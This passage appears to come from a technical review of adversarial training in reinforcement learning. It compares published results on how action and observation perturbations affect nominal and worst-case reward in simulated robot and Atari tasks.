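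An adversary that pushes on a robot's feet needs a simulator that allows such pushes. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, instead let the adversary interfere with the agent's own actions, in one of two ways. In the *probabilistic* version, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α at each step. In the *noisy* version, the robot always executes a blend of the two:

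executed action = (1 − α) × agent's action + α × adversary's action

Replacing the agent's action resembles an occasional sudden shove, while blending it with the adversary's action resembles a steady force or a robot that is heavier than expected. In both versions, the number α sets how much the adversary can interfere, so the designer doesn't have to list the possible errors in the model. However, the adversary can only do what the robot's own motors could do, which excludes many other disturbances.

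Suppose a robot can take a short path along a cliff for a return of 10 or a long, safe path for a return of 9. At one point on the short path, the adversary's action would throw the robot over the edge, for a return of 0. In the probabilistic version, the short path then has an expected return of 10(1 − α). With an exact solution, the robust agent takes the short path when α is below 0.1, with no nominal loss, and the long path when α is above 0.1, with a nominal loss of 1. No value of α can give it a nominal gain, since the baseline already earns 10.

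Tessler and colleagues did report gains in experiments with a robust variant of deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm that learns one definite action for each state. They tuned it on Hopper, trying five values of α, four ratios of agent updates to adversary updates and three kinds of exploration noise, with five seeds for each combination. They then used the best settings, with α = 0.1, on other tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. On most of these tasks, both robust versions beat ordinary DDPG in the undisturbed environment as well as under disturbance. These tasks are a fairer test than Hopper, because the settings were chosen for the robust agents' performance on Hopper.

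The exception was InvertedPendulum, where the probabilistic version did worse than the baseline. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings tuned on Hopper may not suit this task, or that the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn to balance the pole. Performance also fell when they gave the adversary more updates than the agent, instead of fewer, although in theory the order of optimisation should make no difference in the probabilistic version.

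Another experiment tested whether the adversary has to act while the agent gathers training data. The agent gathered its data undisturbed, and the adversary was used only to calculate the updates. The noisy version kept most of its advantage. The probabilistic version also needed the adversary's actions in the data. With them, it beat the baseline even without any other exploration noise.

### An attack that raised the reward

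Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*, used an adversary that has full access to the agent's network and computes each attack from it, without learning. The adversary starts from the agent's chosen action and moves towards actions to which the policy assigns low probability. Once the action stops changing, the adversary shrinks the total change to fit a budget of 1.

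The task was Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft must land on a pad while using little fuel. Each action consists of two numbers between −1 and 1, one for the main engine and one for the side engines. Tan and colleagues measured the adversary's budget in two ways. An ℓ1 budget limits the sum of the sizes of the two changes, and an ℓ2 budget limits the square root of the sum of their squares. With a budget of 1, an adversary that changes both numbers equally can change each by at most 0.5 under ℓ1 and about 0.71 under ℓ2. Every attack within the ℓ1 budget is also within the ℓ2 budget, so the ℓ2 adversary has more attacks to choose from.

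They trained seven agents for each budget with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another algorithm that keeps policy updates small. The mean rewards were:

| Agent and type of attack | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, ℓ1 | 2.21 | 0.74 |
| Trained against ℓ1 attacks | 2.21 | 2.39 |
| Baseline, ℓ2 | 2.21 | 0.60 |
| Trained against ℓ2 attacks | 1.74 | 2.00 |

On this scale, a reward above 2.5 means the craft landed and switched off its engines, and a reward below 1 means it crashed or flew out of the frame. Without an attack, the ℓ1 agents matched the baseline and the ℓ2 agents scored 21 percent less. The paper's conclusion says performance without attacks improved in some cases, but neither group's mean reward was higher than the baseline's. The ℓ1 agents' rewards did vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.54 compared with the baseline's 0.74.

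Both groups of robust agents scored higher under attack than without one. A worst-case adversary could never produce this result, because its budget allows it to make no change, so the worst case is at most as good as the undisturbed one. The figures of 2.39 and 2.00 therefore overstate worst-case performance. The attack has no access to the reward function and relies on the policy's own probabilities instead. It pushes the agent towards actions to which its policy assigns low probability, and these need not be harmful. The robust agents had also been trained with these attacks at every step, so the undisturbed environment was unfamiliar to them.

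### Steering an agent to the wrong goal

A nominal loss also appeared in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020), a study by some of the same researchers. They trained simulated robots to drive to randomly placed goals. A second agent then learned to add changes to the robot's actions that would steer it to a different place. This adversary worked best when it saw only the robot's actions and the distance to its own target, not the robot's sensor readings.

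Adversarial training failed in two of three attempts, one in which both agents started untrained and one in which an untrained robot faced a fully trained adversary. In the third, a trained robot continued training against a trained adversary and learned to resist it, but only with three of five seeds. The order of training matters because an untrained robot under constant attack rarely reaches a goal and so gets little information about how to improve.

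Under attack, this extra training raised the number of correct goals per episode from 0.96 to 5.72. Without an attack, the number fell from 11.5 to 9.44, a loss of 18 percent. The loss was 19 percent in both tests with a larger minimum distance between the correct goal and the adversary's target. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues call the nominal performance comparable in their conclusion and slightly lower in their supplement, but both descriptions understate a loss of nearly a fifth. They selected seeds whose original policies were especially vulnerable, so the improvement under attack may be larger than for a typical agent.

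Like the H-infinity controller in the one-state system, the robots that became more robust acted more aggressively, choosing the largest or smallest permitted action much more often. In a real machine, constantly switching between extremes would wear out parts, which the count of goals doesn't reflect.

### One adversary or several

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) argues that training against a single adversary can leave an agent less robust. In one example, a robot learns to walk east while an adversary blows wind from the north or the south. If the adversary settles on one direction, the robot learns to lean against that wind and keeps leaning after the wind has gone.

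The one-state system shows how costly this can be. Suppose an adversary adds a constant push of 0.5 to the ordinary noise. The best response keeps the LQR gain and subtracts 0.5 from every input. If the push is equally likely to go either way, and the controller has no memory from which to infer its direction, the best linear response is a stronger gain of −0.80 with no offset. The average costs are:

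| Controller designed for | Input u | No push | Push of +0.5 | Push of −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | −0.618x | 1.618 | 2.523 | 2.523 |
| Push of +0.5 | −0.618x − 0.5 | 2.273 | 1.868 | 4.486 |
| Push in either direction | −0.80x | 1.708 | 2.349 | 2.349 |

Designing a controller for one known push raises its nominal cost by 40 percent and makes it much worse against the opposite push, while designing for both directions raises the nominal cost by only 5.6 percent. A large increase in nominal cost therefore does not show that an agent has become robust in general.

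To prevent such specialisation, Vinitsky and colleagues train the agent against a population of adversaries, picking one at random for each episode. The adversaries start from different random weights, and if the agent overfits to one, another can exploit this by attacking differently. Each adversary can add at most 0.25 to any action, while the agent's own limit is 1. The limits apply separately because, if the sum were limited instead, the agent could cancel some of the adversary's influence by always acting at the limit.

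In the first test, agents trained against a single adversary did well against that adversary but very badly against adversaries from other training runs. Agents trained against three adversaries did well against all of them. The reward at the end of single-adversary training can therefore be a misleading measure of worst-case performance.

The next tests used ten seeds and no adversaries, but changed the robots' mass and friction. On Hopper, the average reward over these altered environments was 1182 for ordinary PPO, 1094 for agents trained with one adversary and 2039 for those trained with three. On Half-Cheetah it was 5659 for PPO, 5593 with one adversary and 6323 with five. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the methods differed by less than 2 percent. Although no adversary was present, these averages do not measure nominal reward, because they are taken over altered environments. For Half-Cheetah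 and Ant, friction ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 times its normal value, so no test used normal friction.

The single-adversary results seem to conflict with those of Pinto and colleagues, who found clear gains in robustness to changes in mass and friction. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the earlier adversaries were more useful because their designers had chosen where on the robot the adversaries could push.

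The same experiments included *domain randomisation*, which randomly varies mass and friction during training, without an adversary. On Half-Cheetah, agents trained this way averaged 3864 over the range of environments they had trained on, 32 percent less than ordinary PPO agents that had never seen most of that range. The randomised agents could have learned the same policies as the PPO agents, so their training must have ended far from the optimum of its own objective.

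### Holding the adversary back

Several later methods weaken the adversary for part of the training. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) does this by controlling how rational the adversary is. The adversary receives a bonus for acting unpredictably, and a temperature parameter sets the size of the bonus. At a very high temperature the adversary acts at random, so the protagonist can concentrate on learning the task. The method then gradually lowers the temperature until the adversary is rewarded only for doing harm.

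The curriculum ends with the same game as ordinary adversarial training, so if training always found the exact solution, the curriculum would not change the finished agent's nominal loss. It can help only by leading the two networks to a better solution than they would otherwise reach.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, restrain the adversary according to the robot's state. Their method, RACER, gives the adversary the reward

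adversary's reward = −(protagonist's reward + R)

where R grows as the robot approaches failure, for example when its torso drops too low. The adversary thus pays a penalty when the robot is already about to fall, and it learns to push less in those states. The purpose is to avoid long stretches of training in which the robot has fallen and can learn little. RACER also trains two networks to estimate future reward, as its underlying algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), does, and adds a penalty when their estimates diverge.

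Wu and colleagues tested RACER on four tasks with five seeds. They measured the average reward over a range of masses, friction levels and similar properties with no adversary present, and the reward against a new adversary trained against the finished agent. RACER had the highest average on both measures in every task. Neither measure is nominal reward, and the study gives no separate score for the unaltered environment.

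One comparison nevertheless bears on nominal performance, because in the second test the RACER agents were under attack and the SAC baseline was not. On Walker-Run, RACER scored 300 under attack and SAC scored 261 without one. If the attack lowered RACER's reward at all, RACER would have scored above 300 without it, a nominal gain of at least 15 percent over SAC. The evidence for this gain is weak, because with standard deviations of 47 and 56 over five seeds, the difference is only about 1.2 standard errors, and it is no larger on the other tasks. Tan and colleagues' results also show that an attack does not always lower reward. On Cartpole-Balance, both agents scored about 498.5 out of a possible 500, which left almost no room for a gain.

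### The nominal results compared

The table lists the undisturbed results, with percentages relative to each study's baseline. The budgets are in different units, so they do not show which adversary was strongest.

| Study | Task | Adversary | Budget | Baseline | Nominal change | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto and colleagues | HalfCheetah | Forces on torso and feet | Force cap, size not stated | TRPO, 5093 | +6.9% | Best of 50 |
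| Pinto and colleagues | Walker2d | Forces on feet | As above | TRPO, 5418 | +8.0% | Best of 50 |
| Pinto and colleagues | Hopper | Force on foot | As above | TRPO, 3614 | −0.7% | Best of 50 |
| Pinto and colleagues | Swimmer | Force on centre | As above | TRPO, 358 | −1.1% | Best of 50 |
| Pinto and colleagues | InvertedPendulum | Force on pole | As above | TRPO, 1000 | 0 | Best of 50 |
| Tessler and colleagues | Most MuJoCo tasks | Replaces or blends actions | α = 0.1 | DDPG | Gain, shown in graphs | 5 in tuning |
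| Tessler and colleagues | InvertedPendulum | Replaces actions | α = 0.1 | DDPG | Loss, shown in graphs | 5 in tuning |
| Tan and colleagues | Lunar Lander | Computed changes to actions | ℓ1 budget of 1 | PPO, 2.21 | 0 | 7 |
| Tan and colleagues | Lunar Lander | Computed changes to actions | ℓ2 budget of 1 | PPO, 2.21 | −21% | 7 |
| Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues | Driving to goals | Learned changes to actions | Not stated | PPO, 11.5 goals | −18% | 5, chosen as vulnerable |
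| Vinitsky and colleagues | Hopper, Half-Cheetah, Ant | Learned changes to actions | 0.25 per action | PPO | Main results cover altered mass and friction | 10 |
| Wu and colleagues | Four control tasks | Forces on the robot | Force cap of 0.005 or 1.0 | SAC | No separate nominal score | 5 |

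## Agents trained against corrupted observations

An adversary can also falsify what an agent observes without interfering with the robot's body or motors. A faulty position sensor on a car has the same effect.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes this setting with a variant of the Markov decision process. Each true state s has a set B(s) of states that the adversary may show instead. The agent acts on the state it sees, while the reward and the next state depend on s. An agent without memory can protect itself only by acting similarly in states that the adversary can make look alike. This can reduce nominal reward if the best actions in those states differ, but not if the same action is best in all of them.

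### A fork with two states

Suppose a robot reaches a fork, and its goal is equally likely to lie on the left or the right. Turning left earns 10 if the goal is on the left, and turning right earns 6 if it is on the right. A wrong turn earns nothing. The robot observes which side the goal is on, but an adversary can reverse the observation.

| Policy | Nominal reward | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|
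| Follow the observation | 8 | 0 |
| Left if it shows "left", otherwise toss a coin | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Always left | 5 | 5 |
| Always right | 3 | 3 |

The adversary can show "right" every time, giving the robot no information about the goal. The robot can then earn at most 5 on average, so no policy can guarantee more. Turning left every time guarantees 5 but lowers nominal performance by 3, or 37.5 percent.

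This calculation averages over the two states. Zhang and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires an optimal robust policy to have the best worst-case return in every state at once. At the fork, the best guaranteed return is 10 when the goal is on the left and 6 when it is on the right, but no single policy guarantees both. Zhang and colleagues prove with a three-state example that a policy meeting their definition may not exist. In that example, the nominally optimal policy gets zero return under attack, while a policy that acts at random still gets a positive return.

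Robustness to false observations doesn't always require giving up nominal performance. In the one-state linear system from earlier sections, suppose the controller sees x + d instead of x, so that u = F(x + d). The error d then reaches the state multiplied by the gain F, so a stronger gain can make it more harmful. A constant error of one unit shifts the state by one unit and adds a cost of 1 per step whatever the gain. An error that flips sign at every step adds a cost of 5 per unit of error energy with the H-infinity gain of −1, but only 1 with the LQR gain. LQR's cost is exactly 1 at every frequency, so no other fixed gain has a better worst case against observation errors alone. The nominally optimal controller is therefore already robust to these errors, whereas robustness against forces raised the nominal cost by up to 24 percent. The best action in this system changes gradually with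 the state, while at the fork it switches completely.

### Smoothing the policy

Zhang and colleagues' method adds a penalty to the training objective. For each state that the agent visits, the algorithm searches B(s) for the observation that would change the agent's behaviour most, and penalises the size of that change. The justification is a bound on the harm an adversary can do:

largest loss of return ≤ α × largest change in the policy, with α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × largest reward per step

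Here γ is the discount factor, not the attenuation level. The change in the policy is measured by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical action probabilities and 1 for completely different ones. At γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward per step, but two returns can differ by at most 200 times that reward. The bound is therefore informative only when the change is below about 0.01. It gives a reason to smooth the policy during training more than it guarantees the performance of a finished agent.

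At the fork, a penalty of c for completely different behaviour in the two states does not change the best policy while c is below 3. Above 3, the best policy is to turn left every time. Turning right every time would also avoid the penalty, for a reward of 3, so the agent still needs the reward term to choose between smooth policies.

Zhang and colleagues added the penalty to PPO, DDPG and the deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm that estimates the return of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Simply adding attacked observations to the training data made training unstable or gave little protection against strong attacks. With the penalty, the agents became much more robust, and in some of the ten environments they also got noticeably higher returns without an adversary.

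### Training against a learned adversary

Smoothing deals with a network that reacts too sharply to small changes in its input, but a policy can also be fragile for reasons unrelated to the network. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, demonstrate this on a small grid with a reward of 1 for reaching the target and −1 for entering a trap. They computed the optimal policy exactly, without a network. An adversary that could shift the observed position by one cell led this agent into a trap repeatedly, and the agent never reached the target.

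Reinforcement learning can train an adversary to choose the observations that most reduce an agent's reward. If the agent's policy stays fixed, this is an ordinary Markov decision process in which the adversary's action is the observation it shows the agent and its reward is the negative of the agent's. Earlier attacks had made simulated robots stop, but the learned adversaries made them run backwards and earn negative rewards.

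In alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), the agent and adversary take turns training, as in robust adversarial reinforcement learning. The agent's problem is harder here because it does not see the true state, even when the adversary is fixed. Past observations can help it infer that state, so some ATLA agents use a network with memory. On the grid, a policy that used past observations withstood the same adversary.

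Training a second agent needs extra data. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, avoid this with a method called WocaR, which estimates the worst-case return directly. Their estimate Q satisfies

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ × expected value of [ min Q(s′,a′) over the actions a′ in A(s′) ]

where A(s′) contains every action that some permitted observation could provoke in the next state s′. They compute this set from bounds on the network's output. These bounds may include actions that no attack could actually provoke, which makes the estimate pessimistic. The agent then maximises a combination of its ordinary return and this worst-case return. A smoothing penalty applies most strongly in states where a wrong action would cost most.

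The weight κ on the worst-case return controls the trade-off. At the fork, an agent that maximises nominal reward plus κ times worst-case reward follows its observation if κ is below 0.6 and always turns left if it is above 0.6. Liang and colleagues trained agents with 40 values of κ between 0 and 1 on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Nominal reward fell as worst-case reward rose. This is more direct evidence of a conflict between the two than a comparison of different methods would be, because only the weight changed.

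### Two sets of results for the same methods

Liang and colleagues reran the earlier methods alongside their own. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues did the same three years later in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025). Both studies used PPO and the same adversary budgets, which cap how much the adversary can change each number in the observation. In the table, "attacked" is the lowest mean reward under any attack in the study.

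| Task and budget | Method | Nominal, 2022 | Attacked, 2022 | Nominal, 2025 | Attacked, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | PPO | 7117 | −660 | 5917 | −128 |
| | Smoothing | 3632 | 2512 | 5613 | 2839 |
| | ATLA | 6157 | 2576 | 5082 | 3504 |
| | WocaR | 6032 | 4269 | 4388 | 1566 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | PPO | 3167 | 160 | 3018 | 871 |
| | Smoothing | 3705 | 856 | 3617 | 1528 |
| | ATLA | 3291 | 1232 | 3484 | 1806 |
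| | WocaR | 3616 | 2390 | 3689 | 1575 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | PPO | 4472 | 804 | 3895 | 540 |
| | Smoothing | 4487 | 1042 | 4323 | 281 |
| | ATLA | 3842 | 1224 | 3948 | 2359 |
| | WocaR | 4156 | 2722 | 4579 | 3791 |
| Ant, 0.15 | PPO | 5687 | −2580 | 5628 | −404 |
| | Smoothing | 4292 | −1296 | 5543 | 3196 |
| | ATLA | 5359 | 220 | 5433 | 2408 |
| | WocaR | 5596 | 3164 | 5501 | −637 |

Each row describes one agent per study. Liang and colleagues chose agents with medium performance from 30 training runs and tested them over 50 episodes, while Nakanishi and colleagues tested the agent from the median seed over 20 episodes. Neither table shows how much each method's results vary between training runs.

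Whether nominal reward rises or falls depends on the task. Every robust method in both studies lost reward on HalfCheetah, by 5 to 49 percent, and on Ant, by about 2 to 25 percent. They all gained reward on Hopper, by 4 to 22 percent, and the results on Walker2d were mixed. The budget alone cannot explain this pattern, since HalfCheetah and Ant had the same budget but mostly lost very different amounts.

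The size of the change is much less certain. Smoothing lost 49 percent on HalfCheetah in the first study and 5 percent in the second. Rewards under attack differ even more. WocaR's Ant agent scored 3164 under the strongest attack in 2022, but the 2025 version scored −637. The later study added attackers trained with SAC, and one of them produced the −637. But an attacker trained with PPO, as in the earlier study, also cut the reward to 896, so either the agents differed as well or the later PPO attackers were stronger.

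Training time also affects nominal loss. In the 2022 study, ATLA agents trained for 5 million steps on HalfCheetah and Walker2d because the adversary also needed data, while ordinary PPO agents trained for 2 million. When Liang and colleagues stopped ATLA at 2 million steps, its nominal loss was 32 percent instead of 13 on HalfCheetah and 40 percent instead of 14 on Walker2d, so much of the loss at that point was due to unfinished training.

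### A stronger baseline

SAC is *off-policy*, so it can learn from data gathered by older versions of the agent. It usually needs far fewer steps than PPO, but it is poorly suited to alternating training because the adversary has to learn against the current agent, and an off-policy agent changes constantly.

Nakanishi and colleagues therefore stopped training the adversary separately. Its return is the negative of the agent's, so the agent's value estimates can also be used to find the observations that would harm the agent most. They also weakened the adversary so that it does not always choose the worst observation. In VALT-SOFT, it shows harmful observations more often than harmless ones. In VALT-EPS, it shows the worst observation with a fixed probability and otherwise a random one within the budget. Each cell below gives the nominal reward followed by the lowest reward under attack,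 with the same budgets as before.

| Task | SAC | SAC with smoothing | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10,985 / −51 | 6350 / 2026 | 6027 / 4647 | 5881 / 3584 |
| Hopper | 3199 / 2979 | 3237 / 2947 | 3297 / 3212 | 3228 / 2986 |
| Walker2d | 5866 / 337 | 5840 / 5180 | 5901 / 3442 | 5604 / 4981 |
| Ant | 6583 / −1953 | 6790 / 68 | 6332 / 1487 | 6719 / 2757 |

On HalfCheetah, the robust agents lost 42 to 46 percent of nominal reward. On the other three tasks, nominal reward changed by between −4 and +3 percent. On Walker2d, smoothing kept almost all of the nominal reward and raised the reward under attack from 337 to 5180. Robust training had little room to improve results on Hopper, where ordinary SAC lost only 7 percent under the worst attack.

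The HalfCheetah results also show how much a reported loss depends on the baseline. The VALT-EPS agent earned 2 percent more than ordinary PPO but 45 percent less than ordinary SAC. PPO was far below the nominal optimum on this task, so comparing the agent only with PPO would have hidden nearly all of the loss.

### Can one policy be optimal with and without attack?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argue that the conflict is mostly an artefact of training. They assume that the adversary can never make a state look like one with a different optimal action. Under this *consistency assumption*, they prove that the nominally optimal policy is also optimal against the strongest adversary in every state, because the best action for the state the agent sees is also the best action for the true state.

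The fork violates the assumption because its two states need different turns and the adversary can swap their observations. The theorem doesn't apply, so the nominal loss of 3 remains. Li and colleagues accept that such states exist but argue that they are rare in complex tasks. Replacing the two states with a position x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, tests this claim. Turning left earns 10 in the left half, turning right earns 6 in the right half, and the adversary can shift the observed position by up to 0.05. The assumption then fails only within 0.05 of the midpoint, which is 10 percent of positions.

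| Policy | Nominal reward | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left below 0.5, with scattered errors | 7.99 | 0 |
| Left below 0.5 | 8 | 7.2 |
| Left below 0.55 | 7.7 | 7.4 |

The first policy turns the wrong way in ten strips, each 0.0001 wide and spaced 0.1 apart. These errors are almost invisible in nominal tests, but the adversary can always move the observation into a strip that provokes the wrong turn. Removing them raises the worst-case reward from 0 to 7.2 and slightly improves nominal reward. Raising the worst-case reward further to 7.4, the highest possible guarantee, lowers nominal reward by 0.3. Li and colleagues are thus right that most of the robustness can be gained without losing nominal reward in a case like this, but the policy with the best nominal reward still differs from the one with the best worst-case reward.

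Their estimate of the share of exceptional states is less convincing. They put it at around εᵈ, where ε is the adversary's budget and d is the number of state dimensions. This is correct if the exceptional states surround isolated points. But regions with different optimal actions normally meet along a boundary, and the share of states near a boundary shrinks only in proportion to ε. If the position had a second coordinate with no effect on the reward, the exceptional share would still be 10 percent, not the roughly 1 percent that a small disc around one point would cover. An agent may also have to pass through these states often. On Zhang and colleagues' grid, the adversary could keep the agent from its target just by reporting a neighbouring cell as the agent's position.

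The scattered errors illustrate Li and colleagues' explanation of why ordinary training produces fragile agents. Q-learning reduces the average error of the estimated returns, but that average can be tiny even if almost every state has a serious error near it. Their method, CAR-DQN, aims to reduce the largest error instead. For each estimate, it searches the observations within the budget for the one with the largest error, and it gives more weight to the training examples where that error is greatest.

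They tested it on four Atari games with a budget of 1/255 of each pixel's range. One experiment compared the largest-error objective with the ordinary average-error objective:

| Game | Nominal, average error | Attacked, average error | Nominal, largest error | Attacked, largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 0 | 33.3 | 33.2 |
| BankHeist | 1326 | 0 | 1356 | 1356 |
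| RoadRunner | 43,795 | 0 | 49,500 | 48,050 |

Each score under attack is the lower of the scores from two attacks, both of which use the network to compute each false observation. The nominal changes range from −2 to +13 percent, and attacks barely affect the new agents. The nominal gain on RoadRunner was larger in the main comparison, at 20 percent for one version of CAR-DQN. Extra training may account for part of that gain, because the robust agents in that comparison started from a standard agent trained for 6 million steps and were then trained for 4.5 million more.

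Atari images also suit the consistency assumption. Changing each pixel by 1/255 cannot make a ball on the left appear on the right, so it rarely creates a convincing view of a state that needs another action. The tests did not include a learned adversary, which plans over the whole game. In Liang and colleagues' tests at the same budget, a smoothed DQN agent kept its full Freeway score of 30 against one of the two computed attacks but fell to 20.1 against a learned one. This omission matters less for CAR-DQN, because Li and colleagues certified that for 95 to 99 percent of frames no change within the budget would alter the agent's action. They also certified every frame for their own smoothed agent on Freeway, so no attack within the budget could have harmed it. The smoothed agents in the two studies therefore cannot have been equally robust.

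Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, replace the assumption with a new definition of the problem, in which the adversary may only show states that have the same optimal action as the true one. They repeat the conclusion that robustness need not reduce nominal performance. At the fork, the new definition would prevent the adversary from changing the observation, so the "worst-case" reward would be 8. The definition describes the original problem only if the forbidden observations hardly matter, which Li and colleagues argue is true of complex environments.

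The 2025 paper also extends the method to PPO and to simulated robots with continuous actions, although its theory assumes a finite number of actions. With continuous actions, the consistency assumption, that false observations don't change the optimal action, can fail in every state. It does in the one-state linear system, where every state has a different optimal input, yet LQR still has optimal nominal and worst-case performance. Consistency is therefore sufficient, but not necessary, for robustness without a loss of nominal performance.

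### When the protection is worth its price

Mathias Lechner and colleagues came to a more negative conclusion about adversarial training for robots that learn from sensor data. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021), they argued that it causes characteristic errors in neural controllers, which they classed as transient, systematic and conditional. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) examined whether newer training methods had solved the problem in autonomous driving, mobile robot navigation and gesture recognition. The newer methods improved the trade-off somewhat, but the loss in nominal accuracy still outweighed the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude.

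How much weight a designer should give to nominal and worst-case performance depends on how often attacks occur. At the fork, always turning left earns 5 with or without an attack, while following the observation earns 8 without an attack and 0 with one. Always turning left has the higher average reward only if the adversary is active in more than 37.5 percent of runs. The same calculation with Nakanishi and colleagues' figures, using the lowest rewards under attack, gives a threshold of 51 percent for VALT-EPS on HalfCheetah but only 5 percent for VALT-SOFT on Walker2d. If strong attacks are rare, VALT-EPS is a poor choice on HalfCheetah despite its much better worst case, but VALT-SOFT may still be worth using on Walker2d.

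## Why nominal reward rises in some experiments and falls in others

If two agents have the same information and face the same environment, a genuine nominal gain shows that the baseline fell short of the nominal optimum. Suppose inexact training leaves the baseline short by b. An exactly solved robust design falls short by c, its true nominal loss, and inexact training leaves the actual robust agent short by a further r. Then

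robust agent's nominal reward − baseline's nominal reward = b − c − r

Only c is a loss caused by robustness. The robust agent gains nominal reward whenever b exceeds c + r, and it can lose a lot even if c is close to zero. The term r can be negative, since a partly trained robust agent may be closer to the nominal optimum than a fully trained one. Experiments with simulated robots measure only the overall difference, b − (c + r), and both b and r vary between training runs.

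### Chance, tuning and training time

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the random seed, then split the runs into two groups of five. The average learning curves of the two groups differed significantly (p = 0.0016). *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) reports a similar result and adds that several codebases include tools for finding the best seed. When a study compares two methods using five seeds each, as is common in work on adversarial training, the difference between them may therefore be due to chance.

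Settings matter as much as seeds. When Henderson and colleagues changed the activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) in TRPO's policy network, mean reward on HalfCheetah rose from 1939 to 3041. Three implementations of TRPO with the same network size earned 1939, 834 and 205. These differences are much larger than the nominal gains of 7 and 8 percent Pinto and colleagues found for their best policies. If researchers tune the robust method more carefully than the baseline, b grows and the robust method appears to improve nominal performance.

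Reporting only the best run also distorts the comparison. If rewards are normally distributed, the best of 50 runs lies on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the method with more variable runs can have the better top run even if its mean is no higher. The averages over all 50 runs, which favoured adversarial training on four tasks, are harder to attribute to chance, because the standard error of the difference is only a fifth of the standard deviation between runs if both methods vary equally. The two methods may not have had the same amount of training, however. Pinto and colleagues gave each 500 iterations, but one iteration of adversarial training can contain several policy updates, and they do not say how many.

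Their baseline was probably far from the nominal optimum. The best TRPO policy on HalfCheetah earned 5093, whereas ordinary SAC earned 10,985 in the tests of Nakanishi and colleagues. The two studies may have used different simulator versions and training times, but the baseline's shortfall b was probably thousands of points, much larger than the nominal gain of 351.

More data for the baseline does not always remove the gain. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares a robust method, AD-RRL, with several others that had twice as much data (3 million environment steps instead of 1.5 million). AD-RRL still matched or beat them in every nominal environment. But it also uses a diffusion model, which the other methods lack, and this may have helped it learn more from each step, so the result does not show that the adversary caused the gain.

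### What an adversary might add to training

Pinto and colleagues compare their adversary to hard-example mining, which concentrates training on the examples a model gets wrong. The adversary pushes the robot into states where it is likely to fall, so the robot gets more practice at recovering. This practice could also help when there is no adversary, since a robot sometimes stumbles because of its own imperfect actions.

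In one experiment, Tessler and colleagues let the agent gather its data without interference from the adversary. The noisy version kept most of its advantage, so the agent did not need to visit the states that attacks lead to, which counts against this explanation for that version. The probabilistic version needed the adversary's actions in its data but did not need other exploration noise, so the adversary may have helped mainly by making the agent try actions it would not have chosen.

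Research on visual reasoning also supports the idea that adversaries widen exploration. *Boosting RL-Based Visual Reasoning with Selective Adversarial Entropy Intervention* (2025) describes a method for training models to reason about images, using adversarial attacks that raise the model's *policy entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable its choices are. With one attack step, the extra exploration helped, and the method was substantially more accurate than the same training algorithm without attacks. With two attack steps, entropy rose rapidly, training became unstable, and accuracy fell sharply after 30 training steps.

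If exploration is what matters, ordinary noise might work as well as an adversary. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, added random noise to each update of the policy's parameters. In one test, agents trained with this noise but without an adversary did as well as or better than agents trained against an adversary by ordinary gradient methods. The test measured robustness to changed conditions, so it doesn't directly explain nominal gains, but it shows that a benefit of adversarial training may not require an adversary.

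Tessler and colleagues suggest that robustness to altered actions acts as implicit regularisation. In supervised learning, regularisation keeps a model from fitting quirks of its training examples that new examples lack. But a nominal test uses the same environment as nominal training, so a smoother policy can raise nominal reward only by improving the training itself, for example by making the estimates of future reward less erratic. The closest evidence comes from the smoothing penalty described earlier, which does not disturb the robot. In two studies it raised PPO's nominal reward on Hopper and lowered it on HalfCheetah, but neither study tested whether the smoothness of the finished policy caused the gain.

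An adversary might also push an agent out of a *local optimum*, a poor policy that no small change improves. If a successful run earns 5000 and a failed one 1000, raising the share of successful runs from 20 to 40 percent would raise the mean from 1800 to 2600 without changing the best run. This would fit Pinto and colleagues' results on Hopper and Swimmer.

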